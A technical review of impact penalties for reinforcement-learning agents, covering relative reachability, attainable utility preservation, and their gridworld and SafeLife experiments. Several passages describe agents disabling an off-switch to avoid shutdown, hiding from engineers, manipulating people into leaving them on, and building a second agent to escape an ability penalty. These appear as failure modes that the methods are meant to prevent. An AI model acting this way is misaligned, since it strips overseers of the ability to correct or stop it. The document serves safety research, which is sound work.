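Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to capture the right intuition. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive one from their model of later wishes, in which an unknown second task follows the current one. That task is to reach a goal state $g$, with every state equally likely. If the agent needs $N_g(s)$ steps to get there from $s$, the task is worth $\gamma^{N_g(s)}$ on average. The agent's extra reward in state $s$ is

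$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\, \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{g} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_g(s)}\right],$$

where $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task has ended and $1-\gamma$ before that. The factor $1-\gamma$ is the chance that the task ends at any given step. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, this would be the old reversibility reward.

In this form the agent interferes. Reduce the sushi restaurant to two states, one with the dish on the belt and one with the dish eaten. Doing nothing leads to the second state for good, while an agent that holds on to the dish can still reach either. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by holding on whenever

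$$F(\text{on the belt}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{eaten}),$$

where $F$ gives the probability of each future task. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent leaves the dish alone only if future tasks that need it eaten are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need it on the belt. If the two are equally likely, it always interferes.

The paper defines an incentive to interfere by setting the task reward to zero, so that the agent has no job to do. The agent has this incentive if it can then collect more of the extra reward than it would by following the baseline policy.

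To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy since the start and is now in state $s'$. When a future task is drawn, the real agent sets out for the goal from $s$ and the reference agent from $s'$. The reward comes only when both have arrived, so the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, where $n$ and $n'$ are their travel times. Once the person has eaten the sushi in the reference agent's world, that agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

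### How close the two measures are

In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, this reward turns out to be relative reachability in another form. The later of two arrivals gives the smaller of two discounted values, so $\gamma^{\max(n,n')} = \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. For any two numbers, $\min(a,b) = b - \max(b-a,0)$. If $a$ is the reachability of $g$ from $s$ and $b$ its reachability from $s'$, averaging over all goals (with $\gamma_r = \gamma$) gives

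$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_g \min\left(R(s;g), R(s';g)\right) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_g R(s';g) \;-\; d(s;s').$$

The first term on the right depends only on the baseline state. An agent cannot change what would have happened had it done nothing since the start, so it can raise the total only by reducing $d$, the relative reachability penalty. The agent also has no incentive to interfere, because following the baseline policy gives $s = s'$ and $d = 0$, which is the best it can do.

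The two measures still differ in how the penalty accumulates over time. Suppose an agent loses some options at one step, and $d$ then stays fixed until it finishes its task. Under the future-task reward, the penalty is $(1-\gamma)\beta d$ per step until the end and $\beta d$ at the end, which add up to $\beta d$ after discounting, however long the task takes. Under relative reachability, the penalty is the full $\beta d$ at every step. If the agent needs ten more steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is roughly ten times as large. Relative reachability therefore gives the agent an extra incentive to finish quickly after it has lost options, unlike the future-task reward.

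They also behave differently with the stepwise baseline, where the baseline state depends on what the agent did earlier. The agent then partly controls the first term on the right, and can increase it by keeping the sushi off the belt, which brings the interference back. Relative reachability has no such term. A designer who uses the future-task reward therefore has to compare with inaction since the start and handle offsetting some other way.

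The proof that the agent will not interfere fails when chance is involved. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into the room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the person in the 10% of cases where this would happen, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. To do both, it has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over the possibilities. A programmer can make this comparison possible in a simulator by rerunning the same random numbers without the agent, but cannot do so with a real person.

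### Five gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in five small grid environments. The sushi belt tests for interference. In the vase environment, a vase stands on the shortest path. In the box environment, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. Soko-coin is a variant of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects two or three coins with boxes in its way. The coins vanish when the agent picks them up, so it cannot do its task reversibly.

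The exact agents stored every value they had learned, while the neural agents used a small network to estimate the value of any goal from any state. Both estimated the average over future tasks from a sample of ten. Both also used the largest $\beta$ that still let them do their task, though the neural agents only had to earn 90% of the task reward. The table gives interferences per run for the sushi belt and side effects per run elsewhere.

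| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, neural | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

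The reversibility reward helped only with the vase, the one environment where the agent could do its task and still get back to the start. It did no better than no extra reward with the box or the coins. With the box, this is because the agent always ends up on the far side of it. Its result of zero on the sushi belt is misleading, because the agent can never restore the starting state there. The reward is therefore always zero and gives the agent no reason to touch the dish.

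With a baseline, the exact future-task agent avoided all side effects and interference in the four environments where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the version with three coins. The neural agent could handle that version and reduced side effects from 3 to about 1, which still leaves roughly one box stuck per run. The baseline lowered the neural agent's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 but did not change its side effects.

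These environments are tiny, and the researchers built or chose them to isolate one kind of mistake at a time. Nearly everything an agent could ruin in them was an object it could otherwise move, such as a box. Uniform goals protect such objects well because so many states involve them.

### A dial and a vase

In a simple example, a room contains a dial with 100 positions and a vase that is either intact or broken. The designer treats each of the 200 combinations as an equally likely goal. At first the robot can reach all of them. If it jams the dial, it can reach only the two combinations with the current dial position, so it loses 99% of the goals. If it breaks the vase, it loses the 100 combinations with an intact vase, or 50%. If it must do one or the other, it will break the vase.

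That decision is right if the dial controls Alice's oxygen supply, but wrong if it sets the volume of an old radio and the vase belonged to her grandmother. The percentages are the same in both cases because they come from the number of positions the designer wrote down, and describing the same room differently gives different answers.

| Description of the room | Goals | Lost by jamming the dial | Lost by breaking the vase |
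|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1–100, vase intact or broken | 200 | 99% | 50% |
| Dial high or low, vase intact or broken | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Dial left out, vase intact or broken | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| Dial at 1–100, vase intact in any of 100 places or broken | 10,100 | 99% | 99% |
| Dial at 1–100, vase intact or in any of 1,000 arrangements of pieces | 100,100 | 99% | 0.1% |

(In the last row, the robot can rearrange the pieces freely once the vase has broken.) If the designer lists $m$ dial positions, jamming the dial always loses a share of $1 - 1/m$. If the designer lists $i$ ways for the vase to be intact and $b$ ways for it to be broken, breaking it loses $i/(i+b)$. These counts implicitly weight the dial and the vase. The $\max$ in relative reachability keeps the penalty from falling below zero when the robot gains a thousand arrangements of broken pieces, but those arrangements still shrink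 the penalty for breaking the vase because they increase $b$.

The guarantee for reversible actions also depends on how the designer describes the state. If the description leaves out the vase, a robot that breaks it and walks back to its starting point counts as having returned to the same state, and the $\gamma^k$ bound covers only goals that do not mention the vase. If the description includes the position of every air molecule, the bound covers every goal anyone could have, but the robot can never return to an earlier state. More detail also makes the calculation harder. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* points out that the number of reachabilities to estimate grows with the square of the number of states. The 100,100 combinations in the last row would require about ten billion reachabilities.

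Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning a weight for each state from human feedback. On AXRP, Krakovna went further and agreed with the researcher Rohin Shah that a useful measure of impact cannot be independent of what people value. Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool shows why. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but somebody may mind a great deal if it is special.

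Krakovna preferred the coarsest description that still separates the states people care about. It should distinguish a green vase from a red one if somebody has a favourite, but ignore their molecules. She hoped a household robot would learn suitable features by doing ordinary jobs for people, and that a designer could then build the future goals from those features. She had not tried this and was unsure whether it would remove the need for weights.

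## Attainable utility preservation with random rewards in gridworlds

Relative reachability covers only goals of the form "reach this state", and it needs an estimate for every pair of states. In *Conservative Agency* (2019 preprint, 2020 conference paper), Turner and colleagues tried a set of goals that needed less computation. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), fills a few auxiliary reward functions with random numbers and penalises the agent for any step that changes how much reward it could collect under them. In five small grid environments, agents with this penalty avoided most of the damage that an ordinary agent caused, although the random numbers contained no information about that damage.

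### The penalty

The designer supplies a task reward $R$ and auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. For an action $a$ in state $s$, AUP takes each auxiliary reward in turn. It compares the most the agent could collect after taking $a$ with the most it could collect after doing nothing for one step:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

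Because the formula adds absolute values, a gain on one goal cannot cancel a loss on another. If a step has a penalty of 0.1, the loss on any auxiliary goal is at most 0.1.

In the example of Alice's errand, suppose the robot is in Hall, where doing nothing leaves it in place, and the designer has drawn two auxiliary rewards at random.

| | Hall | Safe | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
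| $R_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Under $R_1$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight gets 0.2 in Hall and then 0.4 at every later step, for a total of $0.2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.8$. If it does nothing for one step, it can still walk around to Safe afterwards, which is worth 7.73 starting from Hall, so waiting gives $0.2 + 0.9 \times 7.73 = 7.15$. The same calculation for the other cases gives the following table.

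| Action in Hall | $Q^*$ for $R_1$ | $Q^*$ for $R_2$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 7.15 | 7.43 | 0 |
| Walk straight | 3.80 | 7.70 | 3.35 + 0.27 = 3.62 |
| Walk around | 7.73 | 7.34 | 0.57 + 0.09 = 0.66 |

Breaking the vase carries more than five times the penalty of walking around it, even though one of the two goals gives its highest reward for a broken vase.

The size of the penalty depends on arbitrary units. Doubling every number in $R_1$ and $R_2$ doubles the penalty but leaves the best policy for each goal unchanged. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total that the agent could collect after doing nothing:

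$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The designer also chooses a weight $\lambda$. The agent's new reward, $R_{\text{AUP}}$, is the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the scaled penalty. In the example the scale is 14.58, so walking straight lowers the robot's reward by $0.25\lambda$ and each attempt to walk around lowers it by $0.045\lambda$. Dividing by the scale cancels the effect of doubling the auxiliary rewards, but not of adding a constant to them. If the designer adds 1 to every auxiliary reward, the penalty stays the same while the scale rises to 34.58, so walking straight and breaking the vase lowers the reward by only $0.10\lambda$. In the paper, the designer can also divide by the penalty of some mild action, which cancels the effect of both changes.

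The weight $\lambda$ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the task reward might be. It also has to scale with that reward, so doubling $R$ means doubling $\lambda$ to get the same behaviour. Alice's robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it has the book, which adds up to 10, but incurs the penalty for the vase only once. It therefore walks around the vase only if $\lambda$ is between about 5 and 99.

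### Learning the values

The agent doesn't know these values at the start. Turner and colleagues used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and action. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the entry for the action it took:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves a table entry towards the new estimate. The agent keeps one table for each auxiliary reward and another for $R_{\text{AUP}}$, and updates all of them after every action. The reward it maximises therefore keeps changing as long as the auxiliary tables do. Turner and colleagues proved that all the tables eventually converge under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, but their proof does not bound how much damage the final policy does.

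### Relative reachability as a special case

Suppose there is one auxiliary reward per state, which pays 1 when the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise, and suppose the agent can collect it only once. If the agent needs $n$ steps to get there, the optimal value is $\gamma^n$, which is the discounted reachability of that state. Averaging over all states, and counting only losses, then gives relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues write both measures as

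$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\left(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\right),$$

where $x$ ranges over goals, $w_x$ is a weight and $s'$ is the baseline state. Relative reachability uses $f(d) = \max(d,0)$, and attainable utility uses $f(d) = |d|$.

The condition that the agent collects the reward only once matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.73, but the value would be 7.29 if the agent could stay there and collect a reward of 1 at every step. Turner and colleagues capped these values at 1 when they ran relative reachability for comparison.

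### Why random goals might protect the true one

Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a game with many rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers correct whatever went wrong before the next round. The aim is to minimise the total loss over all rounds, as measured by the true reward function. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place wastes one round, but one that wrecks an expensive machine also reduces the reward achievable in later rounds.

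This assumes that the designers notice the mistake and can still change the agent. In an interview with AXRP (2021), Turner agreed that the method depends on this assumption, because an agent that nobody can correct may keep doing a modest version of the wrong thing indefinitely. Turner also expected trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on the true goal.

If correction is possible, the agent should keep the true reward attainable until the correction arrives. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves a version of this for agents that learn the true objective only after a delay. In the meantime, such an agent should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the same situation as a two-player game in which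 the human tells the AI the objective later, and the AI maximises its expected performance over the plausible objectives.

That result supports averaging over goals that people might have. It doesn't justify using uniformly random reward functions, most of which describe goals that nobody would have. It also doesn't explain why AUP penalises gains, since a gain in expected performance is good for both players in this game.

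Turner and colleagues can use random goals in place of plausible ones only if the optimal values of very different goals are correlated. For example, someone who goes hiking can't get to the airport as quickly, whatever they wanted to do there. But Turner told AXRP that in 2019 there was no formal explanation for this correlation, only intuitions, such as that a dead agent can achieve neither of two goals.

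AUP needs a slightly different kind of correlation from the one these examples suggest. In Alice's hall, walking straight lowered the value of $R_1$ and raised the value of $R_2$, and both changes added to the penalty, so the direction of a change doesn't matter. Instead, actions that greatly change the values of random goals must also tend to greatly change the value of the true goal.

This is plausible for ordinary damage, such as paint on a factory floor, but random goals can understate or overstate how much a change matters to people. Losing the medicine in the earlier example barely affected the average random goal but was a disaster for the person who needed it. Jamming an old radio's volume dial affected most random goals, though perhaps nobody minded.

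Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a more practical example, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system may then choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the system either stops production or risks releasing the toxic waste. A designer who uses AUP could choose auxiliary rewards that treat the two kinds of waste differently, but would then face the original problem of writing down what people value. Random rewards would distinguish toxic waste from oxygen only by chance.

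### Five environments

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The first poses the same layout problem as the box environment in the previous section, and the fourth is Krakovna's environment with a vase on a conveyor belt.

| Environment | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal square behind a crate | Pushing the crate into a corner for good |
| Damage | Reach a goal square past a pacing person | Bumping into the person, who disappears |
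| Correction | Reach a goal square before an off switch ends the run | Disabling the switch |
| Offset | Take a vase off a conveyor belt | Putting it back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach a goal square while a pallet moves towards a person | Stopping the pallet |

The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers also subtracted 2 from its score if it caused the side effect, but the agent did not observe this penalty. In the Correction gridworld, the agent cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so it does best by letting the run end.

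For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. They set $\gamma = 0.996$ and $\lambda = 0.67$. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its best current policy for 2,000 more. The researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials.

Turner and colleagues then varied $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and the number of auxiliary rewards. With a low $\gamma$, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even moving incurs a large penalty. The best $\gamma$ for Options was about 0.996. When it was closer to 1, the auxiliary values took too long to learn. A small $\lambda$ let the agent wedge the crate. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished by reaching the goal in any environment. Reaching the goal ends the run and leaves every auxiliary value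 at 0, so the penalty equals the scale and the reward for finishing is $1 - \lambda$. Five auxiliary rewards were enough.

Like Krakovna, they suggested starting with a large $\lambda$ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but this can miss the useful range. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add that the designer may not notice when the agent stops being safe. An advanced system might foresee long-term harm that the people watching it do not, so they could lower $\lambda$ below the safe range while the agent's behaviour still looks fine. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) still lists the lack of a principled way to set $\lambda$ among the method's main limitations, along with the amount of computation the auxiliary values require and the lack of guarantees.

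The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. All the agents in the table below, except the ordinary agent and the model-free one, planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
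| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Every version of the penalty prevented the damage in the Options and Damage gridworlds. The failures in the other gridworlds come from the baseline or from how the formula measures change. Relative reachability, for example, counted only losses and used the baseline of inaction since the start. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests with AUP's other design choices. The experiment is therefore evidence that 30 sets of random rewards can replace a complete list of states in a small world, but not that they work better.

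Krakovna and colleagues found much the same in their own comparison of the two measures. With the stepwise baseline, both came close to the best possible score in the sushi, vase and box gridworlds.

### The off switch

The model-free agent failed Correction because it learned from experience alone and could not simulate the future. Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent is on. With $\gamma = 0.996$, an agent that stays on forever collects a discounted total of 250, which it can secure by disabling the off-switch at the first step.

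If the agent does nothing at the first step, $Q^*$ is still calculated as if it will act optimally for the auxiliary reward from the second step onwards. It can still disable the switch then, and doing so is optimal for this reward. The two values therefore differ by at most 1, and the agent receives almost no penalty for disabling the switch at the first step. At the second step, doing nothing would lead to shutdown and the penalty would be close to 250, but by then the agent has already disabled the switch.

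The planning agent avoids this with longer simulations, like those in the previous section. It compares a simulation in which it disables the switch and then does nothing until step nine with one in which it does nothing throughout and ends up off, with all its auxiliary values at 0. The difference in auxiliary values is now large enough to deter it from disabling the switch. The exact length of the simulations did not matter, as long as they included the shutdown.

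This remedy needs a model of the environment, and in the tests the model was perfect. It also looks at only one future moment and, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, misses any harm that comes later. Their version adds up the discounted values at all later steps. Lindner and colleagues object to simulating inaction after every action. For example, a robot that jumps will plan to land properly, but in the simulation it does nothing once it is in the air. They suggest simulating the policy that the agent intends to follow.

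### Penalising gains

Turner and colleagues admit that it seems odd to penalise gains, since nobody minds if the agent becomes better at the true goal. They do so because the designers must also stay able to correct the agent. If a factory robot hides from engineers who are about to switch it off, it can achieve more of almost every auxiliary goal than it could if it were off. A penalty on losses alone would let the robot hide. In the Correction gridworld, the version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch, as Krakovna's agents did when they were penalised only for lost reachability.

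The penalty discourages only some ways of avoiding correction. Turner said on AXRP that it does little to stop an agent from manipulating people into leaving it on, unless the manipulation would also gain the agent power, and that he would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent correctable. Naiff and Goel recount a workaround that Stuart Armstrong described, in which an agent penalized for increasing its own abilities can build a second agent, whose abilities the penalty does not count.

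As Krakovna and colleagues warned, the penalty also applies to improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the system running the chemical plant finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. An impact penalty discourages it from doing so.

AUP also worsens the problem of the open front door from the previous section. Relative reachability gave the agent no reason to close the door, but AUP gives it a reason to leave the door open. The agent is penalized for opening the door and penalized again if it closes it, because closing it saves the vase, which changes the auxiliary values a second time.

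Dividing by the scale can make the penalty for a repair larger than the penalty for the damage it undoes. The agent can lose at most what it had, so the penalty for losses is at most $\lambda$, but the penalty for gains has no such limit. In the earlier room with a dial and a vase, the robot could reach 200 combinations with a free dial and two with a jammed one. The best of $n$ random rewards averages $n/(n+1)$, so if we ignore travel time, the average random goal is worth 0.995 per step with a free dial and 0.667 with a jammed one. With many such goals, the penalty is about $0.33\lambda$ for jamming the dial and about $0.49\lambda$ for freeing it.

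### Whether the result depends on small worlds

Turner and colleagues took the success of five random goals as evidence that values are correlated. They argued that if values were uncorrelated, a designer would expect to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". But five goals could be enough even if none of them resembled the true goal.

In a small world where the agent can wait in any state, and with $\gamma$ close to 1, the value of a random goal depends mostly on the best state the agent can reach. If a side effect puts half of the states out of reach, it removes the best state for about half of all random goals. The chance that five goals all keep their best state is then 1 in 32, compared with 95% if the side effect removed only 1% of the states. Side effects in these gridworlds remove many states. A wedged crate rules out every arrangement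 with the crate somewhere else, and Correction has only about 19 states.

The loss also shrinks as the world gets larger. Suppose a room contains $k$ fragile objects, all intact, and the robot can break any of them but repair none. There are $n = 2^k$ states, and breaking one object makes half of them unreachable, whatever the value of $k$. The average best reachable reward then falls from $n/(n+1)$ to $n/(n+2)$.

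| Fragile objects | States | Chance that five goals all keep their best state | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 16 | 3% | 0.05 |
| 7 | 128 | 3% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3% | 0.000001 |

With 20 objects, most random goals that lose their best state still have another that is almost as good. At the default settings, finishing the task one step earlier is worth about 0.0013, which is roughly two thousand times the penalty for breaking an object. The robot would break one to save a single step. (Travel time would change these figures, probably by making the loss larger, because distant substitutes are worth less.)

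Real environments also react to small actions in ways that gridworlds do not. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic system such as the weather, almost any movement eventually makes the world differ from what it would have been. A penalty on every such difference stops the agent from acting at all. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm.

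Much of this depends on what the random rewards are defined over. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether the goals for a room full of gas should concern its temperature and pressure or the position of every molecule. Turner wanted neither, and said the goals should have the same format as the useful part of the real objective, which probably divides the world into objects and features.

In the room with 20 objects, suppose each goal gives every object one random value if it is whole and another if it is broken, then adds up the values for the objects' current states. On average, each intact object contributes 2/3 to the best attainable total, and each broken one contributes 1/2. Breaking one object therefore lowers the total by about 1/80, instead of a millionth. The values are as random as before, but the designer has told the agent which objects exist and that each one matters separately.

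Turner and colleagues expected to need some information of this kind in larger worlds. They imagined an agent that learns to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, before taking on a bigger job with those three tasks as its auxiliary goals. The agent would be penalized for breaking vases or making a mess without anyone listing these as side effects, but its auxiliary goals would no longer be random. For its larger test, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used a single auxiliary reward, which a program learned from observations without human labels.

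## Attainable utility preservation in SafeLife with one auxiliary reward

The gridworlds had only dozens of states, and their designers had built one side effect into each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game with far more states and many more things to damage. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three are alive, and otherwise dies. Under these rules, some patterns never change and some oscillate, while others grow or collapse when a single cell changes.

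In SafeLife, an agent moves around such a grid and can create or destroy living cells next to it. In some levels it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a blue area, and in others one point for each red cell it removes. Many levels also contain green patterns, which have no effect on the agent's reward. These patterns are often fragile, and a careless agent tends to destroy them while earning points. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

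The side-effect score depends only on the green cells. At the end of a run, the game compares them with the green cells in a baseline copy of the level where the agent never acted. The score is the least moving, adding and removing needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is zero, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that designers use this score only for testing. If an agent trained on it, a good result would show only that designers can protect things they have already listed.

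They also tried a simple penalty, which subtracts $\lambda$ for every cell that differs from its starting state. In levels without spawners where the agent had to remove red cells, $\lambda = 1$ reduced damage to green cells from 27% of the possible maximum to 19%, but also lowered task performance from 76% to 70%. With spawners, the starting-state baseline caused the same interference as on the sushi belt. The penalty applied to every yellow cell a spawner produced, so the agent destroyed them. At $\lambda = 0.5$, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%.

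### A reward that a network can learn

Uniformly random rewards are impractical in SafeLife. A level has billions of states, and if each has its own independent random reward, the agent can't use one state's reward to predict another's, even if the states differ by a single cell. In a million steps, the agent could see less than 0.1% of the rewards. Even knowing the exact values of random goals might not help much. In the earlier room with 20 fragile objects, breaking one hardly changed the average value of a random goal, and a SafeLife level has many more states.

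In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner's group had a neural network produce the auxiliary reward instead. The agent first moves at random for 100,000 steps and records images of the screen. The researchers then train an autoencoder on these images. Its encoder network compresses each image to a single number, and a second network tries to reconstruct the image from that number.

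That number becomes the auxiliary reward. For the next million steps, the agent trains to make it as large as possible, while a network learns to estimate the auxiliary value of each action. The researchers then freeze this network and train a new agent on the actual task for 3.9 million steps. The new agent receives the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the usual AUP penalty, without the division by scale. During this stage $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learns first to do the task and then to do it with less damage. If the penalty is too large before the agent has adapted, it learns to do nothing.

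Nobody ever tells the agent that green cells matter. The method also adds fairly little computation, with each run taking 8 hours of GPU time compared with 6 for an agent without the penalty.

### Results on four tasks

The researchers tested the method on four tasks. In the three "append" tasks the agent creates cells in blue areas, and in the "prune" task it removes red ones. Only append-spawn has spawners, and append-still has more green cells than append-still-easy. For each task they generated four sets of eight levels. They trained each version of the agent 18 times, five times on each of three sets and three times on the fourth, and tested it on the levels it had trained on. The comparison agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty.

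Two other agents also had penalties. One was penalized for any change from the starting state, roughly as in Wainwright and Eckersley. The other used AUP with a random projection, which shrinks the screen image, multiplies each remaining value by a fixed random weight and adds up the results. The table compares all the penalized agents with PPO.

| Task | AUP, reward | AUP, side effects | Random projection, side effects | State-change penalty, side effects |
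|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Higher | 27.8% | Slightly reduced | Low, like AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About equal | About 75% | About equal | Much lower than AUP |
| append-still | Lower | 63% | Slightly higher than AUP | Lower than AUP |
| append-spawn | 111% | 39% | 52% | Usually earned no reward |

(One sentence in the paper lists the random projection among the failures on append-spawn, but the result it reports and its discussion both describe a success.)

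The AUP agent did less damage than PPO on every task and earned less reward only on append-still, where its runs also took about 780 steps compared with PPO's 472. The researchers chose their settings on append-still-easy alone, so the good result on append-spawn did not come from tuning the method to that task.

The exact percentages are less certain, because results varied a lot between sets of levels. When the researchers retested append-still-easy while comparing settings, the default version of AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects, instead of 27.8%, and earned 98% of PPO's reward. When they trained a few agents for three times as long, side effects fell by a further 12% to 53% on three of the tasks but rose by 17% on append-spawn.

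On the three tasks without spawners, the state-change penalty protected green cells about as well as AUP or better. Nothing changes in those levels unless the agent causes it, so counting changed cells comes close to counting damaged green ones. But the penalty also discourages harmless changes, such as pushing a crate that the agent could push back, and the agent consistently earned less reward than with AUP. On append-spawn, where cells change constantly without the agent's involvement, the agent wandered erratically.

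AUP's weak result on prune-still-easy is harder to explain. Turner listed it as an open question in a post about *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, because append-spawn seems to be a much harder task. One possible reason is that the program converts the screen to greyscale before computing the auxiliary reward. Red and green cells then differ only in brightness, so removing a red cell, which is the agent's job, may look much like destroying a green one.

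### How random the reward was

Chance played a smaller part in this auxiliary reward than in the gridworld ones, although the paper describes it as randomly generated. The agent's random moves determined which images the encoder was trained on, and training then adjusted the encoder to output the number most useful for reconstructing them. That number therefore summarises what the levels look like, including the green patterns.

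The random projection is a better test of arbitrary goals because its weights do not depend on the environment, but it clearly helped on only one of the four tasks. Even this reward has more structure than those in the gridworlds, since similar images get similar rewards, which lets a network learn its values. The difference between the two versions led one reviewer of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* to conclude that the choice of auxiliary reward seems to matter.

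Another agent used the task reward itself as its auxiliary reward. It earned about as much as PPO and did about as much damage. The task reward does not depend on green cells, so destroying them did not change its value in a way the penalty could detect. An auxiliary goal has to be sensitive to the things at risk. The encoder provided this sensitivity in SafeLife because those things took up a visible part of the screen.

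Important things may be much less visible in other environments. In a discussion of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a commenter pointed out that an autoencoder would probably miss small but important changes, such as the death of one person in a world full of people. Turner was more worried about distant effects. If a robot greatly affects something a mile away, its auxiliary values may not change, and the robot would probably receive no penalty.

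It is also unclear how much of the result came from preserving the agent's abilities, because the paper does not include a comparison with penalising changes in the encoder's output directly, without auxiliary values. That comparison would have shown whether the agent needed to estimate what it could still achieve or only how different the screen would look.

### Why more rewards did not help

In the gridworld with the crate, AUP needed about five random rewards to work reliably. In SafeLife it worked with one, and using four or eight made the results worse. Turner's group again suspects that the values of different goals are correlated, so losing a pattern will affect the value of almost any single goal. That would explain why extra rewards add little, but not why they make the results worse. The researchers said the result surprised them and that understanding it would require a better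 way to interpret the learned values.

The paper's description of the test suggests that it may not have compared different goals. The test varied the number of auxiliary rewards but kept the default encoder, which has one output, and according to the paper, that output is then the auxiliary reward. Four auxiliary rewards would then be the same goal four times, differing at most in scale, each with a separately trained network to estimate its values. If so, the extra networks added estimation errors but no new goals, and the result is not evidence against using a varied set of goals.

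The researchers created different goals by giving the encoder 4, 16 or 64 outputs and adding these up with random weights, but each agent in that test had only one such goal. More outputs usually meant more side effects, but the goals were also harder to learn. As a reviewer of the paper noted, it is therefore impossible to tell whether the extra outputs were harmful in themselves or the value estimates were just worse.

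A simple calculation shows why a single goal could be risky. Suppose that destroying a green pattern permanently lowers the encoder's output by 0.1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.97, the auxiliary value of destroying the pattern is lower than that of doing nothing by

$$0.97 \times \frac{0.1}{1-0.97} \approx 3.2.$$

If destroying the pattern instead raises the output by 0.1, an agent that does nothing for one step can still destroy it at the next, as with the off switch in the gridworld. The two values therefore differ by only $0.97 \times 0.1 \approx 0.1$, and the penalty is about 33 times smaller.

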